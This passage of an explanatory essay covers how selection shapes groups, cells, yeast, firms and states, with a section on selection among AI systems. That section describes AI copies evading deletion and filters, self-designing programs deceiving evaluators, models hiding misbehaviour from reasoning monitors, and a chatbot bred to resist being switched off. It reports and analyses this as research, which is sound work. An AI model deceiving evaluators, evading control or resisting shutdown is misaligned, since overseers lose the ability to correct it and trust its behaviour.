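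Gardner and Grafen found that all six links hold when the members of each group are genetically identical. If members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproduction, four of the links hold. The other two can fail because a better group may need several new types of member at once, and rare mutants may never end up in the same group. If members differ and can compete to reproduce, Gardner and Grafen can't guarantee any of the links.

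This means that selection between groups isn't enough to justify treating groups with internal conflict as if they acted for their own benefit, though it doesn't prove that they never do. Gardner and Grafen accept treating a group this way as an approximation when its internal conflict has a negligible effect, which they think is true of some species but not most. They leave open whether groups with more conflict might maximise something other than their own reproduction.

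Twyman and Gardner extend the result to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony behaves. If the workers' genes play a part, the queen must be at least slightly related to the workers, or she can't pass those genes on. The proof fails if workers lay eggs or several queens reproduce. Twyman and Gardner note that colonies where one queen has a complete monopoly on reproduction are rare, and known only in some stingless bees and ants.

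### How bodies and colonies limit conflict

Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, which biologists call a single-cell bottleneck, so all the cells of the body are genetically identical apart from new mutations. If each group instead starts with n founders that come together at random, relatedness within the group (r) is 1/n. In the example where each cooperator creates five offspring and gives up one, cooperation spreads with four founders (r = 0.25) but not with ten (r = 0.1). With one founder, r is 1, and a selfish mutation that gets into an egg has to succeed in a body made entirely of selfish cells.

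Honeybee colonies are less genetically uniform, because a queen typically mates with a dozen or more males. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. If twelve males father equal numbers of workers, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, and to other workers' sons about 0.15 on average. Workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, which biologists call policing, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing is a cause of group adaptation rather than an example of it, since a worker's own relatedness to the males is enough to explain the behaviour.

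Something similar happens among genes. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of a gene usually have an equal chance of being passed on. The *t* haplotype in mice has a better chance because it damages sperm that lack it.

Many animals also separate the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, from the rest of the body early in development. A liver cell that divides too often then leaves no extra offspring, because none of its descendants become eggs or sperm. Twyman and Gardner's model applies here too, with the germ line in place of the queen and the other cells in place of the workers. The separation isn't essential, since plants form their flowers, and so their eggs and pollen, from tissue that has already grown leaves and stems.

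### Cancer

These controls limit conflict between cells, but mutations still arise as the body grows and repairs itself. Some make a cell divide when it shouldn't or survive when it should die. Selection within the body then makes that cell's descendants more common than their neighbours. If their number doubled every month, a single cell would give rise to about a billion in two and a half years, enough to form a tumour roughly one centimetre across.

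Bodies have further defences. Damaged cells can stop dividing or kill themselves, and *TP53*, a gene that helps to trigger both responses, is mutated in about half of human cancers. The immune system also destroys some abnormal cells. A tumour that gets past all the defences can kill the body, and its own cells then die too. Selection within a body can therefore favour cells whose growth eventually kills them, because it depends only on which cells are multiplying now.

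A few cancers can outlive the animal they began in because their cells spread to other animals. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial tumour when they bite one another, and dogs spread a different cancer mainly through mating. The dog cancer began in an animal that lived thousands of years ago, and its cells have been moving from dog to dog ever since.

### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, tried to make selection act on groups of cells in the laboratory. They started ten populations from genetically identical single-celled yeast. Every day they let the cells settle in a tube for 45 minutes (later, they spun them briefly in a centrifuge instead), then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and after 60 transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated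 all ten populations. Under these conditions, the clusters were 34 per cent fitter than single cells. Without the settling step, they seemed to be 10 per cent less fit, though this result was statistically borderline.

The clusters formed because daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers, not because separate cells joined. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces this change to the loss of one gene. When a piece breaks off to form a new cluster, all its cells descend from the cell at the break, so the yeast has a single-cell bottleneck without any special adaptation for it.

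Ratcliff and colleagues then gave some clusters only 5 minutes to settle and others 15 or 25. After 35 more transfers, the clusters in the 5-minute group sank about 20 per cent faster than the others. They also grew to more than twice their ancestors' size before reproducing. The researchers conclude that selection acted on whole clusters, because the size at which a cluster reproduces isn't a trait of any single cell.

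Some cells also came to die in a way that seemed to help their cluster reproduce. Offspring clusters were about 40 per cent of their parents' size after 14 transfers, but less than 20 per cent after 60, when more cells were dying. Dead cells seem to create weak points where small pieces can break off, which lets a cluster produce more offspring. When the researchers used a chemical to cause more cell deaths in an early strain, its offspring clusters also became smaller.

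The experiment by Ratcliff and colleagues shows that simple groups can become units of selection within weeks if conditions strongly favour them, but it doesn't recreate the whole path from single cells to animals. When the researchers separated the cells with an enzyme, each one they tracked grew into a new cluster, so the cells hadn't lost the ability to reproduce alone.

### The major transitions

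In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution has repeatedly combined smaller units into larger ones. Separate replicating molecules joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined to form complex ones, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. They also counted changes in how organisms pass on information, such as the origin of human language, as major transitions. According to *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, the common pattern is that units that could once replicate on their own can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger whole.

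Biologists call it a fraternal transition when similar relatives stay together, like the cells of an animal or the sisters in an ant colony, and an egalitarian transition when different kinds of organism combine. Mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria that began to live inside another cell. They still have some DNA of their own, and most animals inherit it only from their mothers. This limits competition between different lines of mitochondria in the same body.

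The role of conflict varies between transitions. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that conflict was absent at the origin of multicellular bodies, because the first clusters of cells were clones, and became important only later. In insect colonies it probably mattered from the start, since even full sisters differ genetically.

### What a group needs before survival can be its aim

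Like a salmon, a group can act as if it had a goal without representing it. It can have survival as an aim in this sense if it meets these conditions:

- Many such groups have existed, and they differed in how long they lasted or how many new groups they founded.
- New groups resembled the ones they came from.
- Members had little chance to gain at the group's expense, because they were clones, because others stopped them, or because they could reproduce only through the group.
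- The traits that keep the group going spread because they helped whole groups. A herd that escapes wolves only because each deer runs for its own life doesn't meet this condition.
- Groups that lasted longer left more descendants. In cool climates, a bumblebee colony dies each autumn after its new queens have left, so selection favours keeping the colony going only until then.

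## Selection among AI systems

People copy some AI systems and delete others, so selection can act on them as it does on chess programs. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this process will tend to make AI systems selfish. He relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies to AI systems: they vary, as GPT, Claude and DeepSeek do; they form lines of descent, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5; and they differ in success, because weaker ones lose out in the market. Hendrycks expects such competition to give AI systems the drives of evolved creatures, including the drives to preserve themselves, dominate others and accumulate resources.

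This conclusion, like Freestone's prediction about AI, depends on the further assumption that the systems people keep and copy are the ones that act to preserve themselves.

### Breeding and going feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) reject this premise in a paper also called *The Selfish Machine*. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The more that intelligent agents direct the process, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild.

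Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* mainly compares AI systems with domestic animals, and counts an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Owners usually put down dogs that attack people, or prevent those dogs from breeding, so selection among dogs has mostly favoured docility. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are more like dogs, since developers decide which ones to keep and want them to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" by reproducing without human supervision.

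Boudry takes selection more seriously than the planning argument as a route to selfish AI. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that natural selection is proven to produce selfish creatures, whereas the planning argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking is connected to motivation.

People can decide which AI systems are copied and still end up with traits that nobody wanted. Suppose a company runs two versions of a companion chatbot with equal numbers of users, and one version pleads with people who try to leave. Each month the plain version loses 10 per cent of its users and the pleading version loses 5 per cent. After a year, the pleading version has about two thirds of the remaining users. If the company then copies the more popular version, it has bred a chatbot that resists being switched off.

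### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They consider systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and suggest that such systems could bring about a new major transition in evolution.

They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

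Müller and colleagues find the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring, because breeding cows for better milk doesn't help them escape from the farm, whereas selecting AI systems for intelligence may help them escape control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But skill with computers could help a system get past security, which chess skill can't do. Boudry's stronger point is that ability alone doesn't give a system a motive to escape.

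They also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues think selection among these models looks more like ecology than breeding, because many people copy and modify them for their own purposes. Some may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. He thinks the users' different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way, and he attributes any harm to the people who chose the traits. Although this identifies who is responsible, a system bred to evade filters is still hard to control.

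Both sides expect that attempts to wipe out feral AI will favour the copies best at hiding, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 hides well. Each search deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of the evasive ones, and the survivors of both kinds multiply at the same rate until the next search. About half of the copies are evasive after three searches, and about 91 per cent after four.

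For this reason, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), recommends "absolute and complete" human control over reproduction. But imperfect control can also work. If the survivors in the example multiply less than tenfold between searches, even the evasive copies die out, unless they become better at hiding first.

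Boudry made a shorter version of his case in a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral". He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close such evolution is. They had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people still choose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. If some AI systems did go feral, he would expect a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a final winner.

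In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. It has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests, but a million copies doing one task a day would cause about ten disasters a day. Müller and colleagues also cite Palisade's hacking experiments. They acknowledge that the ability to self-replicate didn't come from evolution, but think this ability could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the worst outcome is the collapse of human society, they want regulation before the timing is certain.

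Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution has its own downsides, and that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding their genes. This comparison is weaker for software because, unlike a breeder with one dangerous dog, a developer who misjudges a model may release a million copies of it.

He also denies that today's models are deceptive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mislead predators has more offspring as a result, but he says a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds that developers train away deceptive behaviour when they notice it, so deception lowers a model's fitness. But that is true only of the deception they notice. If a model gets into the next generation by fooling its evaluators, its spread does depend on deception.

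*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests how regulators could check whether an ecosystem is forming. Regulators would ask whether a system can create new instances, pass on lasting features such as prompts or memories, vary those features, face selection, and act on the outside world. They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of each agent's ancestry. A system can meet several of these conditions while people still decide what gets copied, so the check should also cover who makes that decision.

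### When AI systems design their successors

Selection becomes harder to predict if AI systems design the next generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which programs propose their successors and people decide how much computing power each lineage receives.

The possible designs form an endless tree. Each program branches to the programs it might design, with a fixed probability for each, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. Harris chose this structure because a single redesign can change almost everything, whereas DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible. A program's fitness, f, is the computing power that people give to its descendants. Let yₙ(t) be the amount of program n in generation t, and let Qₘₙ be the probability that n designs m. The amount of m in the next generation is

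yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

People control f, but the programs themselves determine Q.

If offspring always have the same fitness as their parents, average fitness can't fall, because the fitter types take a growing share of the population. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which follows from the Price equation when the transmission term is zero. In Harris's model, offspring can differ greatly from their parents, so the theorem doesn't apply. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always worse, fitness can fall to zero, because people never have a better program to choose.

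Long-run success therefore depends on what a program's descendants are like. Harris measures this with the "lineage exponent". Let Z(s) be the total amount of a program's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit. The lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit

when that limit exists. It is the average growth factor per generation, calculated as a geometric mean. Suppose program A has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Program B has fitness 1, but all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, A's line is still 3 units and B's has reached 512. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2, so B's line takes over although people first gave A three times as much computing power.

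A descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line already includes everything the descendant produces. Many branches have lower exponents than the ancestor, and when all the exponents exist, these branches shrink to a negligible share of the population.

Harris then adds a condition that makes average fitness converge on the highest reachable value. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only exact copies of itself. Fitness must also have an upper limit. Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. A locked line with fitness 2 doubles every generation. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs are locked, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 (2 × 0.9) per generation. The size of the locked line relative to the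 unlocked population therefore grows at least tenfold about every 22 generations. Locked lines with lower fitness also fall behind, so average fitness approaches 2.

Even if every program has a fixed chance of producing an equally fit successor, average fitness can keep rising and falling forever, because that successor's own descendants may be less fit.

Locked programs, which replicate exactly, eventually make up almost the whole population, even though people rewarded something else and no program needed the goal of copying itself. Harris assumes that every program sometimes makes a locked copy, so the result explains how exact copying would spread but not how it would begin.

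The fittest program may not be the one people want. Suppose a program earns up to 1 unit of fitness for real ability and another 0.5 for convincing its evaluators that it is better than it is. If locked versions of a capable honest program and a capable deceptive one start equally common, the deceptive one is about 58 times as common after ten generations. Harris concludes that selection favours both ability and deception when each adds to fitness. If evaluators could reliably catch deception and withdraw computing power from deceptive programs, deception would reduce fitness instead.

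Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This removes the reward for flattering or misleading a judge, but the test still has to measure the right thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that score best. If the score measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only gets the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner.

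### Agents in a simulated market

An experiment with language models shows how an objective measure can produce a result nobody would want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions they received before each problem.

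Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The agents never learned the payment rules or how they had done, and they had no memory.

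In a neutral version with no payments, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen ones. They ran each version ten times:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral version | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

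The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. An agent in the first market had to get at least 80 per cent of its answers right to avoid losing money on average. In the second, an agent that used 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and was bankrupt by the fifth round, however good its answers were. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so the charge for tokens also selected against accuracy. By the end, some prompts in this market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

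In the neutral version, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, about half as much as in the market that fined mistakes. This rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but the model may tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them, so a control is necessary. Final accuracy in both markets still differed significantly from the neutral version's. Rewriting alone could explain the extra tokens in the first market.

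Selection can therefore change AI agents' behaviour within 25 rounds, without any of them planning the change. The agents that spread in the token market acted in a way that kept them solvent, but they couldn't have been trying to stay solvent, because they didn't know they could go bankrupt.

The experiment is not evidence that selection gives AI systems a survival drive. No agent had a way to resist removal, copy itself or harm a rival, so such behaviour couldn't spread. The researchers also did all the removing and copying, which makes both markets cases of breeding in Boudry's sense. A more direct test would use agents that differ in how readily they accept removal, and measure whether the reluctant ones become more common when nobody rewards reluctance.

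### When selection favours helping people

Selection could also favour AI systems that help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when this would happen if helping takes resources that an AI system could otherwise use to copy itself. AI systems' dependence on people isn't enough for selection to favour helping. If help makes people richer and they then support all AI systems equally, a selfish lineage gets the same support without using its resources to help.

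Lo and Zhao's answer relies on the fact that one fault can disable a whole lineage of identical copies at once. If people are more likely to restore copies that have helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to recover from such a fault.

Suppose that in a normal year a selfish copy leaves two successors and a helpful one leaves 1.5. One year in ten, a fault disables the whole lineage, and people restore every helpful copy but no selfish ones. A lineage of only selfish copies dies out at the first fault, while one of only helpful copies grows by about 44 per cent a year over the long run. The fastest-growing mix is 40 per cent helpful and 60 per cent selfish, which grows by about 55 per cent a year.

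This result depends on the fault being shared. If each copy had an independent one-in-ten chance of a fault, selfish copies would leave 1.8 successors on average and helpful ones 1.45. Selection would favour the selfish copies, even though people still restored only the helpful ones.

Selection favours helping only if people direct their support accurately enough and AI systems depend on it enough. In the example, selection stops favouring any help once about 31 per cent of selfish copies recover from a fault, whether people restore them by mistake or they repair themselves.

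Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to weaken. Some AI systems, such as replicators that spread across many small devices, may invest in restoring themselves. The AI population can also grow too large for humans to support all of it. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others.

Even if selection continues to favour some help, that help may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, selfish AI activity harms people more as the number of AI systems per human rises. A shrinking human population can then restore fewer systems, which reduces the reward for helping. If AI systems can grow without people, this feedback can drive the human population to zero. But if the systems can't restore themselves, they decline as people do, and the harm lessens before humans disappear.

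People could also restrict the systems they judge to be selfish. But if their judgements are imperfect, very strong penalties can give systems more to gain from looking helpful or evading control than from helping. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Even restrictions that produce real help may work only temporarily, because selfish lineages regain their advantage when the restrictions end, unless people still reward the helpful ones.

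## Survival and growth of organisations and states

Unlike the agents in the simulated market, the directors of a real firm know it can go bankrupt, and a government usually knows when a neighbour could conquer it. Both planning and selection therefore shape organisations, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz combined them in a theory of how states behave.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz assumes that states exist in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can protect them. He also assumes that they want to survive, because a state has to exist to achieve almost anything else it wants. Omohundro made the same argument about the chess robot almost thirty years later. Waltz makes an exception for states that want to disappear, and accepts that some may prefer to merge with others.

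According to Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz deduces from these assumptions that states will watch the balance of power closely and try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals, which improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing it. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, rejects the older view that an innate lust for power is enough to cause war. Two governments that want only safety can still arm against each other if neither trusts the other's intentions.

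Waltz compares states to firms in a market, where those that look after themselves badly lose out and others imitate the successful ones. His theory therefore doesn't require every government to reason well. This part of his argument relies on selection, so it works only if states that neglect their safety suffer for it.

### Whether expansion makes a state safer

John Mearsheimer starts from similar assumptions in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), but concludes that the best way for great powers to survive is to gain as much power as possible and try to dominate their region. As E-International Relations summarises his argument, they can't be sure what their rivals intend and can't count on help against a hostile one. This position is called offensive realism.

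Defensive realists such as Waltz reply that a bid for supremacy frightens other states into joining forces against it. Waltz thinks the system tends towards a balance because any state that seeks much more than security provokes a reaction. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, identifies this as the main point on which Mearsheimer breaks with Waltz.

Mearsheimer cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39 times. But he also lists four modern powers that fought major wars for regional dominance and failed: Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, Nazi Germany, and imperial Japan. Only the United States achieved regional dominance. Limited aggression may therefore often succeed even if attempts at dominance usually fail.

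Suppose a great power has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century if it stays as it is. Dominating its region would raise this to 99 per cent, while a failed attempt would lower it to 40 per cent. Trying improves the state's chances only if the attempt is at least 85 per cent likely to succeed. Dominance would help the state survive, but a state that cared only about survival would usually be wrong to pursue it. Gallow and Thorstad make the same distinction between what would help an AI agent and what it has reason to seek.

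In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, Slenzok (2025) objects that offensive realism treats national survival as an absolute goal and neglects economics. Money spent on soldiers and weapons can't go to schools or tax cuts. Most governments accept some risk of invasion to pursue these other aims, just as most people accept some risk of death to drive to work.

### Firms that survive without aiming at profit

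In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict a good deal even if firms had no foresight, because firms that make losses disappear whatever their owners were trying to do.

Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) retells Armen Alchian's example of drivers leaving Chicago. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose at random among ten roads, and only one road has petrol stations. A day later, the only cars still moving are the hundred or so on that road. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict this without knowing anything about the drivers. If the stations moved to another road, the observer could predict that the cars still moving would be on that road instead, even though the drivers still chose at random.

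The same reasoning applies when wages rise. Firms that happen to use more machines and fewer workers will be more likely to survive, so the average firm in the industry will use more machines, even if no manager responds to the higher wages.

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, which is much easier than making the highest possible profit. A badly run bakery can last for decades if the nearest competitor is an hour away. He also thought that managers respond to uncertainty by copying successful firms and by trial and error. He compared imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation.

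The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that this biological analogy leaves out human motives. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can support, but new bakeries open because somebody hopes to make money. If nobody wanted profit, there might be too little competition to remove inefficient firms. Selection among firms can therefore depend on planning even when the survivors succeed by luck.

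### Why selection may favour rigid organisations

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection tends to favour organisations that are slow to change, whereas a planner that wanted to survive would change its methods whenever conditions required it.

Customers and investors want an organisation to deliver consistent quality and account for its decisions, which it can do only if its structure stays much the same from year to year. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the argument that formal goals and standard routines keep the structure stable but also make it hard to change, especially as the organisation gets older and larger. In this argument, attempting to change an organisation's core features makes it more likely to fail.

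Suppose 100 rigid firms and 100 flexible ones all face a 5 per cent risk of failure in a normal year. The flexible firms reorganise one year in five, which raises their risk to 20 per cent in that year and their average risk to 8 per cent. After twenty years, about 36 rigid firms and 19 flexible ones are left. If the market then changes and the rigid firms' risk rises to 12 per cent a year, while the flexible firms' average stays at 8 per cent, the flexible firms outnumber the rigid ones twenty years later.

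Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove that selection raises the median level of inertia over time in a closed population of organisations, one that no new organisations enter. This selection is stronger when an organisation's structure is intricate or opaque, because managers then can't foresee how one change will force others.

The theorem assumes that change is dangerous, but a start-up has no old structure to dismantle. If new firms can enter the market, an industry can adapt and persist by replacing its firms, even if none of them changes much.

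### Patience and accurate beliefs

Economists often use selection to defend models in which everyone is highly rational, as Lawrence Blume and David Easley discuss in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). In this argument, people with wrong beliefs lose money to people with right ones until the first group no longer matters.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, work out when this is true. In a complete market, people can buy a claim that pays out in any particular event, such as a drought in a given year. Each investor has a discount factor β, which measures patience, and gives some probability p to every possible course of events. If two investors, A and B, both have logarithmic utility (each doubling of their spending is worth the same to them), they will divide their spending so that

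A's spending / B's spending = constant × (β_A/β_B)ᵗ × p_A/p_B

where t is the number of years that have passed, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. With logarithmic utility, wealth is proportional to spending, so relative wealth changes by the same factor.

If A and B have the same beliefs and their discount factors are 0.97 and 0.96, A's wealth relative to B's grows by a factor of (0.97/0.96)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8, in 100 years. Mistaken beliefs can matter more than this difference in patience. Suppose half of all years are wet, as B believes, while A thinks the chance is 60 per cent. After 50 wet years and 50 dry ones, A's mistake has reduced A's relative wealth by a factor of about 7.7. B therefore ends up 2.7 times richer relative to A than at the start, despite being less patient.

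Attitudes to risk can change how quickly this happens, but not who survives, as long as the economy's total income stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley also find that, other things being equal, the market favours people who learn by Bayes' rule and start with the truth among the possibilities they consider. Among these learners, it favours those with fewer quantities to estimate.

"Survival" has an unusual meaning here. An investor fails to survive if their spending shrinks towards zero. This can happen to an impatient investor simply because they preferred to spend their money early, in which case they got what they wanted, even though somebody else now owns nearly everything.

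The result can fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. For example, someone who wrongly expects hard times may save more than everyone else and become richer because of the mistake. *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2012) shows that a range of beliefs can survive in such markets whatever people's discount factors, including some beliefs that never approach the truth. Blume and Easley found in a later paper that even in complete markets, meeting the earlier conditions isn't always enough to survive.

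### How long firms last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. About half of the companies disappeared within ten years, though estimates of this period ranged from seven to twelve years depending on the method. A company's risk of disappearing in the next year was roughly the same at every age, except that it was lower in the first few years.

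This differs from the fence posts, where the average hazard rate fell as the weaker posts dropped out. Either listed companies differ little in durability, or the survivors become more fragile with age, which cancels out the effect of losing the weaker companies. Companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer, which is some evidence of lasting differences in durability.

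A constant hazard rate can't describe every kind of firm. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies all faced a risk of dying of about 10 per cent a year, some 4,500 would survive for a century and none would survive for two. But several firms in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, operated until it went into liquidation in 2006.

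Most of the company deaths in this study weren't failures in the ordinary sense. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1 per cent of them, compared with 4.5 per cent for bankruptcy and 3.5 per cent for liquidation. An acquired company may keep its staff, factories and products, so whether it has died depends on what we are counting.

### How long states last

States last longer than firms, but many have disappeared. According to *State Death* (Fazal, 2007), half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, although state deaths have been rare since 1945. If nearly all the deaths happened before 1945, the average hazard rate until then was about 0.5 per cent a year, compared with about 7 per cent for the listed companies. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, study notes on an earlier article by Fazal, gives a lower share, 50 out of 202, for all states that existed between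 1816 and 2003. Many of the 202 were founded late in the period and had less time to disappear.

Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. For example, Poland's neighbours divided it among themselves in the eighteenth century.

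She finds only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival, which is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's theory. She attributes the rarity of conquest since 1945 largely to an international norm that the United States has supported. Small countries with little or no army have survived under this norm, much as the chess program keeps running because its owner pays for the electricity. This evidence fits a criticism described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that Waltz's premises may hold only in some periods of history.

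Researchers disagree about whether states become more fragile with age. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, which implies that an empire's risk of ending in any given year does not change with age. If that risk were 0.5 per cent a year, a new empire and a 200-year-old one would each have a 61 per cent chance of surviving the next century.

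*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) analysed 324 premodern states spanning 5,000 years and found that their risk of ending rose over their first two centuries and then levelled off. An article about the study on Resilience reports the same pattern in two databases. A person's risk of dying rises much more steeply, doubling about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). In the same article, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, who co-wrote the study, says that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition.

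The larger study is stronger evidence, because 41 lifespans are too few to rule out a moderate rise in risk. It also suggests that selection by survival isn't the main influence on young states, because if it were, their average risk would fall with age, as it did for the fence posts. Something must weaken many states during their first two centuries, but the distribution of lifespans can't show what.

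### War and the spread of large states

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested whether war between societies explains where large states arose. They studied "ultrasocial" institutions, such as professional bureaucracies, which help a large society hold together but burden the groups within it.

Their computer model divides Africa and Eurasia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and starts with one small, independent society in each farming square. Squares can gain ultrasocial traits by chance but lose them much more easily. Societies attack their neighbours, and the power of each is

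Power = 1 + β × (average number of ultrasocial traits) × (number of squares)

where β here is the weight of these traits in war. Defenders get a bonus for high ground. If the attacker has power A and the defender has power D, the attack succeeds with probability (A − D)/(A + D), or never if the defender is at least as strong. Suppose β is 1 and both societies are at sea level. An attacker with four squares and an average of three traits has power 13, and a defender with two squares and an average of two traits has power 5. The attack has a 44 per cent chance of success.

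The winner annexes a square, which may then adopt the winner's traits. The square is more likely to adopt them if the winner has more military technologies. These technologies represent innovations such as chariots and cavalry, and they spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe. Large societies can also break up, especially if they have few ultrasocial traits.

Turchin and colleagues compared the results with historical maps from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, looking at how often each square belonged to a large state. They then removed parts of the model to see how much of the variation it could still explain:

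| Version of the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| No effect of elevation | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| No effect of military technology | 16% |

The modeller Russell Thomas wasn't convinced. In his letter *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?* (2013), he pointed out that nothing in the code makes the traits specifically social or military. The "ultrasocial" traits could be any source of power, and "warfare" could be any process by which territory changes hands, including migration. He also noted that chariots in the ancient Near East first spread as prestige objects and became important in war only later.

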